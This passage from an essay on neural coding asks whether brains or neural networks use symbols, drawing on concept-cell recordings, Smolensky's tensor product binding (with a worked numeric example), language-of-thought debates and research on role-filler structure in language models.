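An experiment by Moran Cerf and colleagues, which Roy describes, is better evidence that some neurons behave like symbols, since a symbol should be usable when the thing it stands for is absent. The researchers found four neurons in each patient that each responded to a different picture. They then superimposed two of the pictures, each at 50% visibility, and asked the patient to think about one of them. Every tenth of a second, a computer made one picture clearer and the other fainter according to the neurons' firing. Patients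 made the right picture fully visible in 596 of 864 trials (69%), made the wrong one fully visible in 202 and ran out of time in 66.

The patients could evidently influence these cells by thinking. However, the target picture was on the screen throughout, and as it grew clearer it may have helped drive the cell that responded to it. The experiment used a computer to read the neurons, so it does not show what the rest of the brain does with their firing.

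### What counts as one thing

In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland reply that Bowers never specifies what counts as "one thing". A grandmother is an easy case, but a slice of toast is harder. Nobody has seen this morning's slice before, so recognising it must depend on experience with other slices.

A localist could propose one unit for toast, but that unit would not distinguish buttered toast from burnt toast. Adding a unit for each kind would still leave differences within each kind unrepresented. The localist could instead give every past slice its own unit and let all those units contribute to recognising a new one. But the knowledge used to recognise toast would then be spread over many units, so the theory would no longer be localist.

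This is a good objection to localism as a theory of how people recognise things. It is a weaker objection to the idea that brains use symbols, because symbols are coarse by nature. The word "toast" also applies with or without butter, and English speakers mark the difference by combining words. A brain with symbols could do the same if it had a way to combine them.

Plaut and McClelland also question the recordings, since a cell that seems to respond to one thing may respond to others that nobody tested. For the human medial temporal lobe, they cite a version of the estimate described earlier, which gives 50 to 150 objects per neuron. Bowers had suggested that these might all be stimuli showing the same person. Plaut and McClelland reply that the estimate rests on the share of distinct things that a cell responds to, which is at least 0.2%. If a cell responded to only one thing, that thing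 would be at least 0.2% of everything a person can recognise, which would limit the total to 500, but people can recognise far more.

Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, argue that localist, grandmother-cell and distributed codes are hard to tell apart in real data and seem to lie on one continuum. They suggest measuring how sparse a code is instead, and expect codes to be distributed in primary sensory areas and sparser in higher areas. A measure of sparseness describes the recordings better than any of the three labels. It doesn't settle whether the brain has symbols, because it measures how many neurons are active, not how their activity combines.

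A model with one neuron per concept can still be useful if the brain uses groups of neurons. Lynch (2025, *Using Single-Neuron Representations for Hierarchical Concepts as Abstractions of Multi-Neuron Representations*) proves that a network with one reliable neuron per concept accurately simplifies a network with many unreliable ones, for one kind of recognition task. A diagram with one "Ann" neuron could therefore correctly summarize a brain with thousands of them. But the proof covers neurons that act as backups for one another, and does not cover cells that each help represent many unrelated concepts.

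Even a perfectly selective cell may not do anything important. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2023) describes a network trained to sort images into trees and non-trees. Removing a subset of its category-specific units did not affect its performance. The paper also points out that no known patient has lost the ability to recognise just one face or object. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if thousands of cells stood for one person and were scattered among cells for other people, no ordinary injury would destroy them and spare their neighbours.

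### Binding Ann to a role

Grandmother cells would not be enough for a symbol system even if they existed. If the cells for Ann, Bo and thanking fire together, an observer can tell who is involved but not who thanked whom. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A dedicated cell for every possible sentence would solve it, but with just 1,000 people and 100 verbs, sentences of the form "Ann thanked Bo" would require about 100 million cells.

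Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, proposed a solution that needs neither dedicated cells nor nameable ones. It describes a structure as a set of fillers, such as Ann and Bo, paired with roles, such as agent (the one who acts) and patient (the one acted on). Each filler and each role is a pattern of activity, written as a list of numbers. For example:

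- Ann = (3, 1) and Bo = (1, 2)
- agent = (1, 1) and patient = (1, −1)

To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in one list by every number in the other, an operation called the outer product, or tensor product. For Ann as agent, the products are 3 × 1, 3 × 1, 1 × 1 and 1 × 1, which we can store as the activity of four units. We then add the pattern for Bo as patient to get a pattern for the whole event.

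| What the pattern stands for | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann as agent | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Bo as patient | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Ann thanks Bo (the sum of the two rows above) | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Bo thanks Ann | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

We recover the agent from the third row by averaging units 1 and 2, which gives 3, and units 3 and 4, which gives 1. The result, (3, 1), is Ann. We recover the patient by taking half the difference within each pair, which gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The result, (1, 2), is Bo. The same steps applied to the last row return Bo as the agent and Ann as the patient. Every step is a weighted sum, so a simple layer of units could perform it.

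None of the four units stands for anything with an everyday name. Unit 1 is equally active in both sentences, so it doesn't indicate who thanked whom. Unit 2 has an activity of 2 whenever the agent's first number exceeds the patient's by 2, whoever they are. Yet the four units together specify who is involved and in which role.

With different lists, the same scheme produces nameable units. If Ann is (1, 0), Bo is (0, 1), agent is (1, 0) and patient is (0, 1), unit 1 is active only for "Ann as agent", and the other units have equally clear names. Smolensky shows that nearly all the earlier localised schemes for representing structure in networks are special cases of this kind. A system can therefore represent the same structures with or without nameable units, depending on the lists chosen, and this is the clearest reason to reject the first premise.

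Recovery is exact here because the two role lists are at right angles. *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016) notes that it can also be exact when they are not, as long as no role list is a weighted sum of the others. But with two numbers per role, at most two roles can meet this condition, and a third would interfere with them.

Tensor products also need many units. Binding a filler vector of 1,000 numbers to a role vector of 10 takes 10,000 units. Making the whole event a filler in a larger one, as in "Cy knows that Ann thanked Bo", multiplies that by 10 again, to 100,000.

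Engineers have built networks that use these tensor product patterns. Microsoft Research's *Next-generation architectures bridge gap between neural and symbolic representations with neural symbols* (2019) reports that adding them to a transformer raised the best score on a set of mathematics problems from 76% to 84%. This shows that learning systems can make good use of tensor products, but not that brains or ordinary networks use them without having them built in.

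### The language of thought

Smolensky developed tensor products partly in reply to a 1988 argument by the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. They argued that anyone who can think that Ann thanked Bo can also think that Bo thanked Ann. This is easy to explain if both thoughts contain the same parts in different arrangements, as the two sentences do. A network that only associates patterns might have one ability without the other. They concluded that connectionist networks either fail to explain thought or merely implement a symbol system.

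Smolensky argues that a network that only implemented a conventional symbol system would be just as brittle as that system. He wanted a third option. In a tensor-product network, extracting the agent is a mathematical relation between two patterns rather than a step in a program.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that a tensor product does not really contain its parts. The list for Ann, (3, 1), doesn't appear anywhere in the pattern (4, 2, 3, −1), so they thought it could not cause anything. That requirement seems too strict. If later units extract the agent and the network's next action depends on the result, the information about Ann affects what the network does, even without its own location in the pattern.

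The language-of-thought hypothesis holds that thinking uses language-like representations. Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum revived it in a much-discussed 2023 article. They list six features of such a system, including discrete parts, roles that are independent of what fills them, and logical operators. They argue that these features occur together in visual perception, in the reasoning of infants and animals, and in fast, automatic judgements. Their evidence is mostly behavioural, so it is compatible with many arrangements of neurons.

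Piccinini, in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, argues that evidence about neurons has to count. Any hypothesis about language-like representations requires hardware that can process them. Piccinini separates several versions of the hypothesis:

| Version | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Representational | some mental states represent things in a language-like way |
| Computational | in addition, the system processes these representations by computation |
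| Classical | in addition, the representations and computations are digital |
| Nonclassical | the same as the computational version, but the representations and computations are not digital |

A language-like system must at least have parts that act as subjects and predicates, combine them into simple sentences, and combine those into complex ones. Piccinini concludes that neuroscience rules out the classical version of the language of thought hypothesis, which Fodor defended. The best-supported version is nonclassical and fairly narrow. In this version, some of the human thinking that supports language and is supported by it uses neural representations that mirror part of sentence structure, while ordinary neural processes do the computing.

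Fodor's defenders often reply that neurons matter only to how the brain implements a computation. They argue that a word processor is the same program on two different chips, so studying the chip reveals little about the program. Piccinini answers that an algorithm needs a suitable architecture, the organised set of components that carries it out, and that we can identify the brain's architecture only by studying neurons. This is reasonable, but his argument then depends on whether neural signals are digital. The evidence that most neurons have no nameable meaning does not address that question, because the bits of a digital computer have no nameable meaning either.

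Piccinini also accepts that the meaning of a large pattern of neural activity may be hard to break into interpretable pieces. A language of thought could therefore exist without its parts being obvious to a neuroscientist.

### Doubts about neural codes

In *Neural coding*, a reply to commentators on an earlier article, Brette (2019) makes the more radical objection that neural activity isn't a code. When researchers say that a neuron encodes an angle, they have found a correlation that holds in one experimental context. The firing rate of the "vertical" cell described earlier, for example, indicates a bar's angle only if contrast, position and the animal's running stay fixed. Brette thinks it is a mistake to treat such correlations as building blocks that the brain reads and manipulates. If the meaning of a cell's firing changes with the context, the cell does not supply a context-free symbol.

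Brette gives the example of the heart cells that set the heartbeat. They fire faster when an animal runs faster, so their firing rate correlates with running speed, but nobody thinks they represent running speed. Two commentators, Schultz and Gava, agree that calling this a code would be unreasonable, and define neural codes as the rules by which sensory events map onto neural activity. Brette replies that this definition does not explain why the heart cells don't qualify.

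Other commentators defended codes in different ways:

- Gallistel argued that an animal that steers by the sun has to subtract the sun's current direction from the direction it wants to travel, so its brain must encode both angles. Brette thinks this mistakes a theorist's solution for the animal's.
- De Wit and colleagues said that the important question is what the brain can decode, not what an experimenter can. Brette answers that the brain does not literally turn its activity back into angles or other properties of the stimulus.
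- Lehky and Sereno proposed looking at whole populations and at the relations between their responses. Brette replies that a list of numbers has no more structure than a single number, and that the observer, not the brain, notices the relations.

Brette's point about context is convincing for single neurons but less so for populations. The activity of unit 2 in the table can't be interpreted without the other units, but the procedure for finding the agent works in every sentence. A population can therefore carry stable information even though each member's contribution varies with context.

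The last reply to Lehky and Sereno, which is harder to dismiss, is that the four numbers in the table have no structure until something averages the right pairs and acts on the result. If only a scientist does that, the structure is in the scientist's analysis. Brette still accepts a form of representation, but he thinks of it as a property of processes in an organism rather than as a coded message. Researchers looking for symbols therefore also need to identify a process that uses them.

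The philosopher Rosa Cao reaches a related conclusion by considering what receives a neuron's signals. Cao argues that a signal carries genuine meaning only if its receiver can gain rewards from its surroundings by acting on the signal and has some flexibility in how it responds. An animal that hears an alarm call meets both conditions, but the next neuron in a circuit hardly meets them, because it has little access to the world outside the body and mostly just fires or stays silent. Cao concludes that signalling between single neurons carries meaning only weakly, at best, and that genuine representation of the world needs the whole organism as the receiver.

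One could reply that connections between neurons change with reward, which gives each cell a little flexibility over time. One could also draw on Roy's account of meaning. When a "robin" cell fires, it activates cells for birds, animals and their properties, and Roy identifies the meaning of "robin" inside the brain with all of this knowledge. But this also makes the meaning depend on many cells, which is close to Cao's point. If Cao is right, a lack of nameable neurons is unsurprising and does not count against symbols at the level of the whole brain.

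### What would count as finding a symbol

A correlation between a neuron and a thing is not enough, as the heart cells show. The definition of a symbol suggests three further requirements:

1. **Reuse.** The same item has to appear in different contexts and combinations.
2. **Binding.** The activity has to specify which item fills which role, including in combinations that the system has not met before.
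3. **Effects that depend on structure.** Changing who fills which role, and nothing else, has to change later processing in the way that the new arrangement requires.

A system can reuse its representation of Ann even when a decoder trained to recognise her as the agent fails to recognise her as the patient. In the example above, Ann as agent is (3, 3, 1, 1) and Ann as patient is (3, −3, 1, −1), and these patterns are at right angles. A decoder that had learned to tell Ann from Bo as agents would give the same output for both as patients. A researcher relying on this test would wrongly conclude that the system's two patterns for Ann have nothing in common.

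A better method is to estimate the lists for fillers and roles from some combinations, then use those lists to predict the activity for other combinations. If the predictions succeed, the system is building its patterns from reusable parts.

### Roles in a language model

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* to test whether ordinary networks develop tensor products during training. They began with small networks that had learned to reverse lists of letters. In each network, an encoder turns the list into a pattern of activity, and a decoder turns that pattern into the reversed list. The researchers fitted a tensor-product formula to the encoder's patterns, with letters as fillers and positions as roles. They then gave the decoder the formula's output in place of the encoder's pattern.

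The decoder produced exactly the right list at least 99.98% of the time in all ten copies of one kind of network when the roles counted each letter's position from both ends of the list, but it did poorly when every letter had the same role. The formula did not succeed merely because it had many adjustable numbers, because across several network designs and tasks, a scheme with 729 possible roles, based on each letter's neighbours, did worse than the two-ended scheme with 21. When the task was to sort letters alphabetically, which made their original order irrelevant, the formula worked well with a single role.

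McCoy and colleagues then tested large language models, including OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. While GPT-OSS performed arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar tasks, they replaced its internal patterns for the varying parts of the input with the formula's output, and its behaviour stayed largely the same.

These results meet the three requirements better than most. The researchers fitted the formula to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, and it still worked when "scientist" was the subject. This supports reuse and binding, because the formula would have failed if the model stored "scientist as subject" as a separate, unrelated item. For effects that depend on structure, the researchers edited the pattern for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object. The network then behaved as if it had received "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

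None of this requires any unit in the model to stand for a nameable thing. The formula's final step can stretch, rotate and compress the pattern, so the individual numbers can be impossible to interpret even if the structure is exact. This fits the nonclassical option Piccinini describes, although that argument is about brains.

The result has limits. The researchers chose the fillers and roles in advance, and a formula that succeeds may contain distinctions that the model lacks. The formula describes the finished patterns, not how the model produces or uses them. The researchers also generated the sentences from a small grammar they wrote. In a separate test on the patterns that seven models form at the end of a sentence, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar, so those patterns may mostly record word positions. Word positions are enough to tell "Ann thanked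 Bo" from "Bo thanked Ann", but a language of thought would need more.

### Concept cells and the missing roles

The closest comparable result in a brain is probably from Bausch and colleagues, whose patients read a question and then compared two pictures. This is good evidence of reuse, because the question did not affect most of the cells that distinguished between pictures, and other cells responded only to the question. A brain that keeps the item separate from the task can reuse the same item in different tasks and the same task with different items, as a symbol system would.

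The evidence for binding is much weaker. To answer the question, a patient presumably has to keep track of which picture came first, but a cell that always fires for a biscuit does not show whether the biscuit was first or second. In this respect concept cells resemble units 1 and 3 in the table, which show who is involved but not who did what. A few cells responded to particular combinations of picture and question, but this isn't evidence of binding either, because such a combination is not an item in a role. The researchers could not test for effects that depend on structure because they recorded the cells without changing their activity.

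The monkeys that had to remember two objects in order, described earlier, offer a better chance to test binding. Some of their prefrontal neurons responded to an object only when it came first, which is what binding an object to a position would produce. McCoy and colleagues point out a strict prediction that researchers could apply to such recordings. In a tensor product, each item adds the same amount to the pattern whatever fills the other positions. So for every neuron, and within one task,

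response to (A then B) − response to (A then C) + response to (D then C) = response to (D then B)

because the contributions of A and C cancel. At least one of the recorded neurons would probably fail this test, since it responded to certain second objects only after one particular first object. If most of the population failed too, a simple tensor product would be the wrong description of how these monkeys stored the sequence. If most passed, the recordings would contain reusable parts bound to positions, and researchers could then try altering one binding to see whether the monkey chose the objects in the order the new pattern specified.
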